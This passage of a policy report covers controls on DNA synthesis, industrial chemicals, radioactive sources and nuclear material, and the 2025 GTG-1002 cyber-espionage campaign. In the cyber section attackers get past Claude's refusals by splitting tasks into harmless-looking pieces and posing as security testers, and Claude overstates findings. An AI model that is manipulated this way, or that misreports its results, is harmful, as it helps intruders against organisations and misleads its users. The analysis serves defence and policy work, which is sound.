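A laboratory with a benchtop synthesiser can make DNA without ordering it. The new American policy therefore requires new synthesisers to run only jobs that verified screening software has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. In *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese report on the policy, 王 (2026) cites the biosecurity researcher Gigi Gronvall, who worries about the many machines already in laboratories, which the requirement does not cover. The policy encourages manufacturers to buy these back or exchange them but does not require it. Gronvall also points out that biologists can alter DNA in many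 ways that don't involve ordering it.

Someone could also divide a dangerous sequence among several sellers, so that none of them sees the whole. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, quoted in the same report, thinks the American policy leaves this possible. No company can detect a split order from its own records alone, so the Senate bill would support systems that detect such orders across companies without revealing what each customer is working on. The buyer would still have to assemble the pieces correctly, which takes the kind of laboratory skill that most novices in the Cambridge trial lacked. This would be much less of an obstacle for a trained biologist.

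Of the complaints about screening, cost affects companies most directly. Gronvall told KBIA that the price of making genes keeps falling while the cost of screening stays roughly fixed, because a near-match takes up a highly paid employee's time. Screening therefore makes up a growing share of the price. One answer is to make the software free. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* presents an automated system that is free to use, keeps customers' sequences private and also works on benchtop machines. Another answer is to make screening compulsory. AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* argues that this protects responsible firms, because competitors that refuse to screen would lose access to the world's largest market. Free software does not cover the cost of human review, however, and the government's part also needs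 money. NIST has a lot to do in a short time, and Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts that the funding is certain.

The human review is expensive mainly because almost every alarm is false. Suppose, again with invented figures, that sellers receive a million orders a year, of which ten are malicious. If the software catches all ten and also flags 1% of the harmless orders, staff must review about 10,000 harmless orders to find the ten. They may grow careless, or annoy so many scientists that some switch to a less strict seller. Loosening the criteria to catch redesigned proteins produces more false alarms unless the software also gets better at telling harmless proteins from harmful ones. Checking customers in advance helps, because a seller can clear a known vaccine laboratory much faster than a stranger.

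The hardest proteins to screen for are harmful ones that resemble nothing in any database. Even the free screening system's developers expect it to weaken gradually as protein design advances. *Beyond sequence similarity* proposes predicting from a sequence what the protein would do. It argues that although the number of possible proteins is vast, those that work must obey physical and biochemical constraints that a model can learn. It suggests starting with toxins, where a single protein can do the damage, before moving on to pathogens, whose harmfulness depends on many parts working together. The start-up Radical Numerics already claims to have a model that identifies both natural and AI-engineered pathogens, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A Startup Wants to Fight AI Bioweapons with AI*.

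For now, attackers have a similar problem, because they cannot know that an entirely new toxin works without making and testing it. That protection may weaken as automation makes testing cheaper. Hindustan Times reports that OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks connected GPT-5 to an automated laboratory, which tested more than 36,000 reaction mixtures and cut the cost of making a standard protein from $698 to $422 per gram. People still had to keep the laboratory running.

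Screening is still worthwhile despite these gaps. It costs little compared with a pandemic, and it blocks the simplest route, ordering a known dangerous sequence from a catalogue company. Like other controls on materials, it is least effective against well-funded groups.

### When screening fails

Gronvall calls screening only one measure among many, and wants more money for vaccines, hospital preparedness and other measures against pandemics. Bernardi and colleagues would class most of these as defence or remedy.

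The first task is to notice the outbreak. People shed many viruses into sewage, often before they see a doctor, and a sample from one treatment works can cover hundreds of thousands of people. In the United States, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention pay for a national wastewater system, and state and local health departments collect most of the samples. Some of the best evidence that this works comes from London, where British health authorities found poliovirus in sewage in 2022 before any doctor had reported a case. They offered an extra vaccine dose to all children in the city aged one to nine. No case of paralysis followed, though nobody can know how many there would have been without the extra doses.

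Routine wastewater tests detect only particular pathogens and would miss an unexpected one. Metagenomic sequencing reads all the genetic material in a sample and can in principle reveal something new. Chinese scientists used it on samples from patients' lungs to identify the virus that causes Covid-19. Those patients were already seriously ill. Finding a new virus early in sewage is harder because it makes up a tiny share of the genetic material. The non-profit SecureBio is attempting this in the United States, largely with philanthropic money. Its project has not yet detected a new pandemic, and it is difficult to test whether it could.

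Cleaner indoor air reduces the spread of airborne diseases, including those nobody has identified. Buildings can bring in more outdoor air, filter the air they recirculate or disinfect it with ultraviolet light. Researchers in Lima piped air from a hospital's tuberculosis ward to guinea pigs and found that 35% of the animals became infected when the air was untreated, compared with 9.5% when ultraviolet lamps were on in the ward. There is less evidence from schools and offices, partly because people there also catch diseases elsewhere. The American health research agency ARPA-H funds work on monitoring and cleaning indoor air, but building owners would have to pay for most installations. Because much of the benefit goes to other people, owners will probably invest too little without subsidies or building standards.

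Protective equipment can also work against an unknown airborne pathogen. An N95 respirator, a tightly fitting mask, must filter out at least 95% of test particles of the size that is hardest to catch. Results in hospitals are less clear than in the laboratory, because people take masks off and badly fitting ones leak. Supply is a more basic problem. The US government released about 85 million N95s from its national stockpile during the 2009 influenza pandemic and did not replace most of them, so hospitals ran short in 2020. Reusable respirators would be easier to stockpile because each one lasts for months.

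Vaccines take longest but can protect the most people. Regulators first authorised a fully tested Covid-19 vaccine about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, and researchers at Imperial College London estimated that vaccination prevented at least 14 million deaths in its first year. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, which governments and charities fund, wants to cut the 11 months to 100 days by preparing vaccines for whole families of viruses in advance. AI may help, and *Protein design, generative AI and biological security* notes that researchers have already designed proteins that bind to influenza and Covid-19 viruses and might lead to treatments. Some public funding is being withdrawn, however. In August 2025 the US health department announced that it was winding down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million, although the fastest Covid-19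 vaccines used mRNA. Even if the 100-day target is met, factories would need more time to make enough doses for everyone, and until then people would depend on early detection, clean air and masks.

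## Chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons: controls on materials

Making a chemical weapon or a bomb also requires materials, many of which are ordinary industrial goods that factories and farms keep in bulk. Governments can require owners to guard these stocks, sellers to check their customers, or both. From 2007, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) required owners of the most dangerous stocks in the United States to guard them. Congress let the programme lapse in July 2023, eight months after OpenAI released ChatGPT.

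### What CFATS required

The programme covered more than 300 chemicals and addressed the risk that someone would release one on site, steal it for use elsewhere or sabotage it. Any site that held or planned to hold more than a set quantity of one of these chemicals had to tell the Department of Homeland Security, whose Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) then decided whether the site was high-risk. GAO, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported in *Chemical Security* (September 2026) that about 3,200 sites were high-risk in 2023, or 7% of the roughly 45,000 American facilities that made, used or stored hazardous chemicals.

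Each high-risk site had to write a security plan that met 18 standards on matters such as fences, access and cybersecurity. CISA aimed to inspect each site every two years and could order it to correct any problems. The site also had to have the government check anyone who could enter sensitive areas unescorted against its terrorist watchlist. Companies can't do this themselves because they have no access to the list.

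Even at its height, the programme left out some dangerous stocks, because the law exempted sites such as public water systems, sewage treatment works and certain port facilities.

### What stopped

Since 28 July 2023 CISA has had no power to make sites report their chemicals, admit inspectors or follow their security plans. Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* reported that the roughly 100 inspectors kept their jobs at first and moved to a voluntary programme. This programme, ChemLock, offers free advice to any site that asks.

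Four months later, Kelly Murray, then CISA's head of chemical security, described the losses in *Resilience in a Time of Uncertainty* (Murray, 2023). The agency had been carrying out about 160 inspections a month, and more than a third of them found gaps. Examples in GAO's report include alarm systems nobody monitored, wrongly labelled chemicals and missing background checks. Murray also estimated that at least 200 more facilities had acquired chemicals that needed better protection. CISA no longer had an accurate map of where such chemicals were.

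Both CISA and the companies GAO interviewed consider the end of the watchlist checks the most serious loss. The checks had covered about 500,000 people and found 13 who were on the list. Murray argued that CISA would probably have found another in the first four months of the lapse, when companies had to decide on access for about 36,000 people without a check. That roughly fits the earlier rate of one match per 38,000 people. If companies kept hiring at the same pace, they would have missed about nine matches by September 2026.

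The checks cost about $500,000 a year for some eight years, or roughly $300,000 per match. It's hard to say whether that was good value. The government suspects the people on the watchlist, but they may not have been planning to attack a chemical plant. The checks may also have discouraged some people from applying for jobs at these sites, who would not appear in the count of matches.

### The argument over renewal

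The House of Representatives voted 409 to 1 for a two-year extension, according to Axios (2023). On 26 July, the day before the deadline, Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which any senator can block by objecting. Rand Paul, a Republican, objected. Their exchange appears in the Congressional Record's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023).

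Peters argued that terrorists are more likely to try common industrial chemicals because these offer a simple way to make a weapon. He said that without the programme, sites would no longer have to maintain their security measures and the government could not warn them about specific threats. He listed Dow, BASF and several trade associations among the supporters of a longer, five-year extension.

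Paul answered that companies had protected their plants before the government got involved, because they had money invested in them and their insurers required fences. He thought the rules were expensive, and suspected that big companies liked them because small competitors could not afford to comply. He also complained that the Senate's homeland security committee had held no hearings on whether the programme worked, and that the programme duplicated other agencies' work.

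Paul's argument about incentives is good for damage to the plant itself but much weaker for theft. A stolen container costs the company little more than the price of its contents, while the people a thief might injure with it may live hundreds of miles away. Because this harm falls on others, the incentives Paul described do little to prevent it. Insurers also cannot check the watchlist. As for small competitors, the supporters Peters listed included associations of chemical distributors and farm suppliers, which have many smaller members.

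The complaint about hearings is stronger, because the programme started badly. In 2014 Republican staff on the Senate's homeland security committee found that the government had inspected almost none of the higher-risk sites, although the programme had cost $595 million, according to Insurance Journal (2014). They found "little, if any, evidence" that the spending had made the country safer, according to The Washington Times (2014). Inspections were routine by 2023, and CISA estimated that the programme had improved security at high-risk sites by nearly 60% on average, according to HSToday. But that is the agency's own figure, and it measures security arrangements rather than attacks prevented. GAO hoped to analyse the old inspection records but found that CISA no longer kept them in a reliable form, so a proper evaluation may no longer be possible.

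Paul offered to let the extension through if the Senate attached his bill to have all new legislation checked for duplication with existing programmes. Peters refused because several committees had concerns about that bill and it had nothing to do with chemicals. The Senate could still have held an ordinary vote, but that takes time, and it was about to leave for the summer.

Later attempts also failed. In January 2024 the head of a distributors' association told ICIS that Paul remained the main obstacle and showed little interest in discussing the matter (*No end in sight for lapse of US chemical anti-terrorism program*, 2024). That June, supporters tried to add a renewal to the annual defence bill, but a House committee blocked a vote on their amendment (HSToday). Paul became chairman of the Senate's homeland security committee in January 2025.

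The programme had still not returned in September 2026, and its voluntary substitute, ChemLock, had shrunk. GAO found that the number of active CISA staff working on chemical security fell from 214 to 52 in one year, and that most of ChemLock's on-site assessments had stopped. Companies told GAO that they no longer knew whom to call. Chemical Facility Security News (2026), a specialist blog, predicted that rebuilding the old programme would be difficult and that Congress might at best authorise an improved version of ChemLock.

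GAO recommended a voluntary way for companies to have their staff checked against the watchlist. The department refused, citing privacy, legal problems and cost. It asked GAO to consider the recommendation fulfilled, arguing that existing help such as ChemLock already met its intent. That claim is hard to accept because ChemLock does not check anyone against the watchlist.

### Europe's rules for sellers

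CFATS mainly protected large stocks of chemicals on site. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2019/1148* (2019) covers sales of explosives precursors, chemicals that can be used to make homemade explosives. It replaced a 2013 law that, by the EU's account, had not adequately prevented criminals from getting the precursors. One weakness was that the rules differed between countries, so a buyer could look for a more lenient one.

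Members of the public may not buy the most sensitive precursors above certain concentrations. Governments can license exceptions for some of these chemicals, but only where ordinary people have a legitimate use for the stronger product. A business must declare how it will use the chemical, and the seller must consider whether that use fits the business's trade. For example, farms and hairdressers may both have good reasons to buy restricted chemicals, but they usually need different ones.

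Sellers must also train their staff, keep records of sales and watch for suspicious orders. According to a European Parliament summary, they must report any suspicious order within 24 hours to a national contact point that is open day and night. *Precursors to explosives*, guidance from Luxembourg's civil protection authority (HCPN), adds that sellers should regularly check their stocks and must report significant thefts and losses within 24 hours. Online marketplaces must detect and report suspicious sales on their sites, but do not have to verify buyers.

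CFATS could make it harder to steal chemicals from a warehouse or get a job in one, whereas the European rules can catch someone who tries to buy them. However, the European rules cover only explosives, and they depend on a shop assistant or software noticing something odd, which may not happen if the buyer is patient and has a plausible story. As with synthesis screening, compulsory checks at least protect careful sellers from losing business to careless ones, if every country enforces the law.

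The United States has no general equivalent. In 2007 Congress ordered the Department of Homeland Security to regulate sales of ammonium nitrate, the fertiliser used in the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995. The department proposed rules in 2011 but never completed them.

### A drug-discovery model that proposed poisons

As with biological weapons, AI can suggest new substances and can also make existing knowledge easier to use.

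The best-known example of the first effect comes from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American company that uses AI to look for medicines. A Swiss government laboratory invited the company to speak at a conference about how new technologies might contribute to chemical weapons. The company's software normally penalises molecules that it predicts will be toxic, but for the talk the researchers made it favour them. *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022) reports that in less than six hours the software proposed about 40,000 molecules that it scored as highly toxic, including known nerve agents and many that appeared to be new.

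The researchers made none of these molecules. A toxicity score is a prediction based on substances that chemists have already tested, and it may be wrong about unfamiliar ones. Some may be impossible to make or break down within minutes. An attacker would still have to obtain the ingredients, produce enough of the substance without being poisoned, store it and find a way to spread it.

People with far more resources than a lone attacker have failed at those later steps. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists, plenty of money and a purpose-built plant. Like most would-be attackers, it did not need a new molecule, and it used sarin, a nerve agent known since the 1930s. Its 1995 attack on the Tokyo underground killed more than a dozen people and injured thousands. The attack would probably have killed many more if the sarin had been purer and the cult had spread it more effectively.

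New molecules matter more for the controls themselves, many of which are lists. A seller who checks orders against a list of ingredients may not recognise the ingredients of a new poison. The Chemical Weapons Convention partly solves this problem by banning any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, listed or not. But its routine declarations and inspections still rely on lists, which governments are slow to change. They added the Novichok nerve agents in 2019, more than a year after someone tried to murder a former Russian spy with one in Salisbury, England.

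### Chatbot queries before two explosions

The second effect, easier access to existing knowledge, has already appeared in police investigations. On 1 January 2025 a soldier in the US Army's special forces blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He shot himself just before the explosion, which slightly injured seven other people. Six days later the police said he had used ChatGPT in his planning, asking it about explosives, ammunition and fireworks. Sheriff Kevin McMahill said it was the first case he knew of in the United States in which someone had used ChatGPT to help build a particular device. OpenAI said the model had given only information that was already public and had warned against harmful or illegal activities.

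The queries show that he used a chatbot, but not that it gave him uplift. He was an experienced soldier, and a search engine might have served him just as well. To establish uplift, investigators would need evidence that he had tried and failed without the model, or that it had corrected an important mistake.

In a second case, in May 2025, a man set off a car bomb outside a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing himself and injuring four others. Federal investigators said he had asked an AI chat program about explosives. They also accused another man of sending him large amounts of ammonium nitrate. That man died in custody before trial, so no court tested the evidence against him.

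If the accusation was true, this bomber needed a supplier as well as information. European sellers would have had to ask the supplier why he wanted the ammonium nitrate, or refuse to sell it to him if he was buying as a private person. He might still have lied successfully, but someone would have had at least one chance to become suspicious before the explosion, whichever chatbot the bomber used.

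The developer of a closed model can also alert the police when a user's questions look serious. Serious questions are hard to identify, because many people ask about explosives out of curiosity, for school or for a novel. If the user runs an open-weight model at home, the developer cannot alert the police, and investigators may find the questions only if they recover the computer.

AI could also weaken the checks on buyers. A chatbot can write a convincing explanation of why a small business needs a certain chemical, and image generators can help forge a licence. Sellers should therefore confirm with the issuing authority that a licence is genuine. They could also use AI to compare orders and identify customers whose purchases don't fit their stated trade.

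### Radioactive sources

A radiological weapon, or dirty bomb, spreads radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. It would probably kill few people through radiation, but it could make part of a city unusable for months or years. The idea is simple enough that a chatbot can add little. The main obstacle is getting a strong radioactive source.

Many of these sources, some of them portable, are kept in places without heavy security. Hospitals use them to treat cancer and to irradiate blood for transfusions, and industrial firms use them to inspect welds and sterilise medical equipment. In a 1987 accident in Goiânia, Brazil, scavengers took a source from an abandoned radiotherapy clinic and broke it open, not knowing what it was. Four people died, about 250 were contaminated, and the authorities examined more than 100,000.

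Licensing is meant to keep strong radioactive sources away from people who have no legitimate use for them. In 2022 the US Government Accountability Office reported that its investigators had used forged licences to buy radioactive material from two American companies. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which oversees these licences, has since worked on stricter checks. Forging licences is one of the few steps in a radiological attack that AI could make noticeably easier.

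Guarding radioactive sources helps, but replacing them with other technology removes the danger permanently. The US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) pays for locks, alarms and training at hospitals and other sites. It also offers to remove machines that irradiate blood with caesium-137 and to pay part of the price of an X-ray machine that does the same job. Caesium deserves priority because these machines usually contain it as a powder that disperses easily and is difficult to clean up. Congress set a goal of eliminating caesium blood irradiators in the United States by the end of 2027, but left participation voluntary. Norway and France have already switched to other methods.

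Removal also has risks. In 2019 contractors removing a caesium machine from a research building in Seattle accidentally damaged the source. The leak contaminated 13 people, and the clean-up cost more than $100 million. Removal therefore needs care, and the accident gives some idea of what a deliberate release might cost.

Replacing radioactive sources with machines is harder in poorer countries. X-ray machines and the linear accelerators used for radiotherapy need reliable electricity and skilled maintenance, while a radioactive source keeps working through a power cut. Wealthy countries that want these sources replaced will probably have to pay for both the machines and their upkeep.

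### Nuclear material

Nuclear weapons are the opposite case, because their materials are rare, expensive and closely guarded. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, known as fissile material. Making either takes large industrial plants, years of work and usually the resources of a state. (The use of AI in the command of existing nuclear weapons is a separate danger.)

Information has long been a smaller obstacle than materials. In 1964 the American weapons laboratory at Livermore asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a nuclear bomb from public sources. By 1967 they had a design that the laboratory considered credible, but they had no fissile material, so they could not have built it. An AI model that shortened those three years to three weeks would still leave its user without fissile material.

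The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Countries without nuclear weapons that have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty must declare their nuclear material and let the agency verify it. Inspectors compare the records with their own measurements, seal containers and install cameras. They can therefore detect missing nuclear material before anyone has built a weapon, but missing industrial chemicals are hardly ever detected that early.

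The system still has large gaps. The world has well over 1,000 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, most of it in Russia and the United States, and the IAEA does not inspect military stocks there. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States helped Russia improve the security of its material, but Russia ended most of this cooperation in 2014. American programmes have also helped convert or close more than 100 research reactors and similar facilities that used highly enriched uranium, which leaves fewer places where a thief could find it.

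AI might matter more to a government that already has nuclear plants and engineers, since it could help them solve technical problems faster. Developers have trouble testing for this because much of the relevant knowledge is secret, so they need the government's help even to know what their models should refuse. Anthropic therefore worked with the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) on a filter to separate dangerous nuclear questions from harmless ones, and reported in August 2025 that the filter was right 96% of the time in early tests.

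### The two international agencies

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, which 193 states have joined. It held its first global conference on AI in Morocco in October 2024. In 2025 a working group of its Scientific Advisory Board began to study how AI could help people design or produce chemical weapons and help inspectors detect them. The OPCW can advise governments and inspect declared chemical sites, but it has no authority over AI companies. Its members have to make and enforce national laws on who may buy or hold dangerous chemicals, and such laws can easily lapse, as CFATS did.

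The IAEA has focused more on using AI. Its cameras record far more footage than inspectors can watch, so it has been developing machine-learning software that picks out the moments when something moves. It also uses AI to search satellite images and published documents for signs of undeclared activity. In December 2025 it held its first international symposium on AI and nuclear energy, which was mostly about nuclear power for data centres and using AI in power plants.

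Better software can help inspectors only where they have access or overhead images. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA could no longer verify what had become of about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the level usually used in weapons. The agency was still asking Iran for access to the uranium in November 2025.

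## Cyberattacks: the espionage campaign of 2025

A cyberattack takes computers, skill and time, and AI can supply some of the skill and save a lot of the time. Controls on materials cannot slow an attack down, because it needs no laboratory, chemicals or uranium. In November 2025 Anthropic described what it believed was the first large cyberattack carried out mostly by an AI system. It blamed a Chinese state-sponsored group that it named GTG-1002.

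### The campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) says the company noticed the attacks in mid-September. The group had targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed that the group had broken into "a handful" of them.

The attackers used Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for writing and running software, inside a larger system that gave Claude tasks and tracked the results. People chose each target. Claude then surveyed the target's computers, looked for weaknesses and, once a person approved, exploited them to break in. It collected passwords, tried them on other machines, and sorted the data it found by likely intelligence value. A person made the final decision on what to steal.

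Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work. The attackers got around this by splitting each attack into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, and by pretending to work for security firms testing their clients' defences.

Claude reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results. Anthropic considers these mistakes an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

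Anthropic estimated that AI did 80–90% of the work and that people had to step in at perhaps four to six important points in each attack. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, thought the campaign would have taken about ten people without AI, according to CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*. If both estimates are right, AI saved the labour of eight or nine people. But Klein also said the hardest part was building the system around Claude, which people did.

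The 80–90% figure describes how the attackers divided the work between AI and people. It doesn't measure uplift, meaning how much AI added to what the attackers could already do. Ordinary hacking software has long automated some of the same tasks, and Jen Easterly, a former head of the US cybersecurity agency CISA, pointed out that outsiders still didn't know which tasks AI had sped up. It's also unclear how Anthropic measured effort. In its two worked examples, Claude worked for one to six hours and a person for two to 20 minutes, so the person's share was only about 3–5% of the total time.

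### What Anthropic could and could not do

Anthropic could monitor its own service, and over ten days it traced the campaign, banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations and worked with the authorities. It later improved its software for detecting this kind of misuse. These measures probably limited the damage, but some of the break-ins had already succeeded.

Anthropic found signs that the group had passed its access to victims' networks to other teams for longer-term spying. Only the victims could shut those teams out, because banning an account does not remove an intruder from a network.

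Anthropic also could not see whether the group was doing the same thing with another company's model or an open-weight one, or stop it from switching. Some attackers already use open-weight models. Google suspects that a group linked to China ran open-weight models inside cloud systems the group had broken into, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026). Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen Russian hackers adapt and retrain open models, according to ITPro's *The NCSC says AI-powered cyber attacks are coming for UK firms*.

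A developer may mistake an attacker for a customer even on its own service. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a politically motivated hacker who ran a month-long campaign using stolen API keys, the codes that identify a paying customer's software. The hacker's requests seemed to come from the keys' owners, who also paid for the usage.

A closed model still has some advantages for defenders. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop that she found it odd for Chinese spies to choose an American service where somebody was likely to notice them, and suggested they might have wanted publicity. Anthropic also reported in September 2026 that it had found no malicious cyber activity on its strongest models, Fable and Mythos, which have extra safeguards. That is encouraging, though Anthropic could have missed some.

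*What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) recommends focusing on the downstream effects of misuse because skilled users can still turn to open models.

### The dispute over the disclosure

Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, which are traces such as internet addresses or file fingerprints that let other organisations check whether the same attacker has been in their systems. The British security researcher Kevin Beaumont wrote that Anthropic's report gave defenders nothing to act on, and that the techniques it described were off-the-shelf and already detected by existing tools. A consultant quoted in The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* rated the report "90% Flex 10% Value". The security news site BleepingComputer asked for technical information and got no answer, according to an excerpt in the AI Incident Database.

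Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it had information-sharing agreements, but did not want to release them to the public. Secrecy can make sense, since attackers can also learn from published indicators what they need to change. But private sharing works best for well-connected organisations, and a medium-sized chemical company may lack the necessary connections.

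If Beaumont is right that existing tools detect these techniques, indicators would have helped more with finding past attacks than with blocking new ones. Defenders might have learned more from the roughly 25 targets where Anthropic confirmed no break-in. Anthropic did not say whether these targets had better defences, Claude failed, or the attackers lost interest.

Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the story, because it sells Claude to defenders and used the report to recommend AI for defence. But few companies would want to invent a story in which their product helps foreign spies. Anthropic was more open in its September 2026 report, which included indicators for several groups.

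### How attackers used AI in 2026

Anthropic found that by 2026 every type of attacker it investigated was using AI in much the same way as GTG-1002, helped by publicly available software for running AI attacks. The politically motivated hacker with the stolen keys, who seems to have worked alone, targeted 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, and got into at least 14. Another group, which included two undergraduates at a Chinese university, targeted about 50.

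Google, which investigates break-ins for clients as well as misuse of its own models, has seen a similar change. SiliconANGLE reports that one suspected criminal used a set of AI agents to steal thousands of login credentials in under six hours. But Google had not seen anyone use a fully autonomous system against real targets. Anthropic describes some attacks that ran for hours or days with very little supervision. Much of the difference probably comes from how the two companies define "fully autonomous", since people in Anthropic's cases still chose most of the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them.

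Many attackers use AI for more routine work. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) mentions an Iranian group that used AI to find email addresses and translate deceptive messages. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) reports that, of 832 accounts Anthropic banned for cyber misuse in the year to March 2026, 67.3% had used AI to write malware or other attack software. Attackers who used other models, or whom Anthropic never caught, may behave differently.

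The methods are mostly old. Anthropic lists stolen passwords, phishing and devices that had not been updated, and says that none of the operations in its 2026 report depended on an entirely new technique. Google, however, reported an attacker with a tool for exploiting an unknown software flaw, and believes the tool was developed with AI. The NCSC had seen no real attack on British organisations in which AI made a new class of attack possible, according to techUK's *AI didn’t create the weaknesses, it’s revealed them* (2026). At large organisations, 88% of incidents began with phishing, misuse of valid accounts, or an attack on a public-facing application or remote-access service (ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’* (2026)).

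The NCSC's evidence is especially useful because the agency doesn't sell AI and sees attacks from the victims' side. But it is limited because victims often cannot tell whether the sender of a phishing email had help from a chatbot.

AI has not yet caused an obvious surge in serious cyber incidents in Britain. The NCSC counted 80 "nationally significant" incidents in the year to August 2026, down from 204 the year before (DIGIT, 2025). These counts depend on what victims report and how the agency classifies it, so the fall may not mean Britain has become safer. The NCSC's head, Richard Horne, expects a possibly unprecedented rise in incidents because attackers can now find old weaknesses much faster.

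The larger effect of greater autonomy is to make attacks cheaper, which makes it worthwhile to target organisations that were once too small or too much trouble. Autonomy does not necessarily make a single attack worse, and Anthropic notes that a person directed every step in several of its most serious cases.

### What the targets could do

Because the methods are familiar, the familiar defences still work. The first is access control. An attacker cannot log in with a stolen password alone if the system also requires a physical key or a passkey, which is a login credential stored on the user's device. Employees should also have access only to what they need, as in the example of the arms manufacturer.

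Dividing a network into sections with separate controls limits how far an intruder can go. In one of the successful break-ins of 2025, Claude mapped the victim's whole internal network and picked out its most valuable databases. If the victim had divided its network this way, the attackers would have needed to break through again at each boundary. Separation costs money and annoys staff, which is partly why many organisations put it off.

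Logging means keeping records of who did what on a system, and it helps only if a person or program checks them. Claude's speed should have made it easy to notice, because no human makes several requests a second for long. It also tried stolen passwords systematically across many machines. A defender can exploit this by planting a fake password that no employee has reason to use and setting an alarm that goes off when anyone tries it.

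Defenders have little time to react, however. Anthropic's 2026 cases include break-ins that took two or three hours, so a security team that reads its alarms the next morning may be too late. Software can lock a suspicious account immediately, but it will sometimes lock out an innocent employee. A hospital may reasonably accept a slower response than a bank if an automatic lockout could stop a doctor from opening a patient's file.

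Large organisations can afford these measures more easily than small ones. In November 2026 the British government announced £2.4 million to give small and medium-sized firms 75% off a basic security certificate. A broader bill on cybersecurity duties was at a late stage in the House of Commons in May 2026, according to POST (2026), the UK Parliament's research service for science and technology.

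### Warnings and shared information

A security agency can warn victims that have not noticed an attack. The NCSC's Early Warning service matches reports of suspicious activity with the organisations that have signed up, and ITPro reports that the service alerted 8,500 organisations to suspected break-ins during the year. Enrolment rose by 52%, according to techUK's *NCSC Annual Review*. An agency can also combine reports from several developers and victims, which could reveal that a group banned from one model has moved to another.

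Agencies can also publicly name the attackers. In the 2025 case Anthropic did so with "high confidence", but published little evidence. Klein mentioned similarities to earlier Chinese operations and targets that would have interested China's Ministry of State Security, and said that he could not reveal everything. The attackers also mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seem to have stopped for a Chinese holiday, but this is weak evidence because another group could imitate those hours. Attribution may also become harder, because Anthropic no longer considers an attack's sophistication a reliable sign that a government is behind it.

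Industry groups can pass indicators from one victim to other potential victims. Banks, hospitals and electricity companies have had such groups for years. These groups depend on companies' willingness to share, and lawyers often advise against it. An American law that protects companies from some of the legal risks of sharing lapsed on 30 September 2025, around the time Anthropic was investigating GTG-1002. Congress temporarily restored it six weeks later.

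Shared indicators also go out of date faster than they used to. In 2026 Anthropic found a suspected Russian espionage group whose AI agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware, and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. A file fingerprint from the old version can't identify the rebuilt one. Information about an attacker's behaviour should stay useful for longer, because attackers can change a file more easily than they can change how they move through a network.

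### Indictments and sanctions

Governments can try to deter cyberattacks by prosecuting or sanctioning those responsible. Anthropic's report on GTG-1002 named no person, company or government agency to charge or sanction, so investigators would first have to identify the attackers, perhaps with account records from Anthropic.

The United States has done this in other cases. In 2014 it charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. None has stood trial, since China does not hand over its citizens. In September 2015, after the United States threatened sanctions, the two governments agreed not to use hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye observed a large fall in break-ins by Chinese groups, but the fall began in 2014, before the agreement, and a reorganisation of the Chinese military may explain part of it. By 2018 American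 officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement.

The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage against governments, which most large states practise. Criminal charges can still expose individual hackers to arrest when they travel abroad. In July 2025 Italian police arrested a Chinese man at an airport in Milan on American charges that he had hacked Covid-19 researchers for the Chinese state. Sanctions can freeze a company's foreign assets and drive away its customers, which matters more to a private contractor than to an intelligence officer who never leaves China.

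### Recovery

Some attacks will succeed, and the right response depends on what the attackers did. GTG-1002 stole information, and restoring from backups cannot undo that. The victims had to find and close any hidden accounts, replace passwords, work out what the group had copied and assume that China now had it.

Backups matter more when criminals lock or destroy data. In May 2021 a ransomware attack forced Ireland's health service to shut down its computer systems, and hospitals went back to pen and paper. The criminals handed over the decryption key within a week, but the health service still took about four months to restore all its servers. Hospitals therefore need printed forms, and staff who have practised using them, so that they can treat patients for weeks without computers.

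The hacker who used the stolen keys also tampered with a victim's backups, so that restoring them would have let the hacker back in. Organisations should keep some copies offline, where an intruder cannot reach them, and regularly test whether they work.

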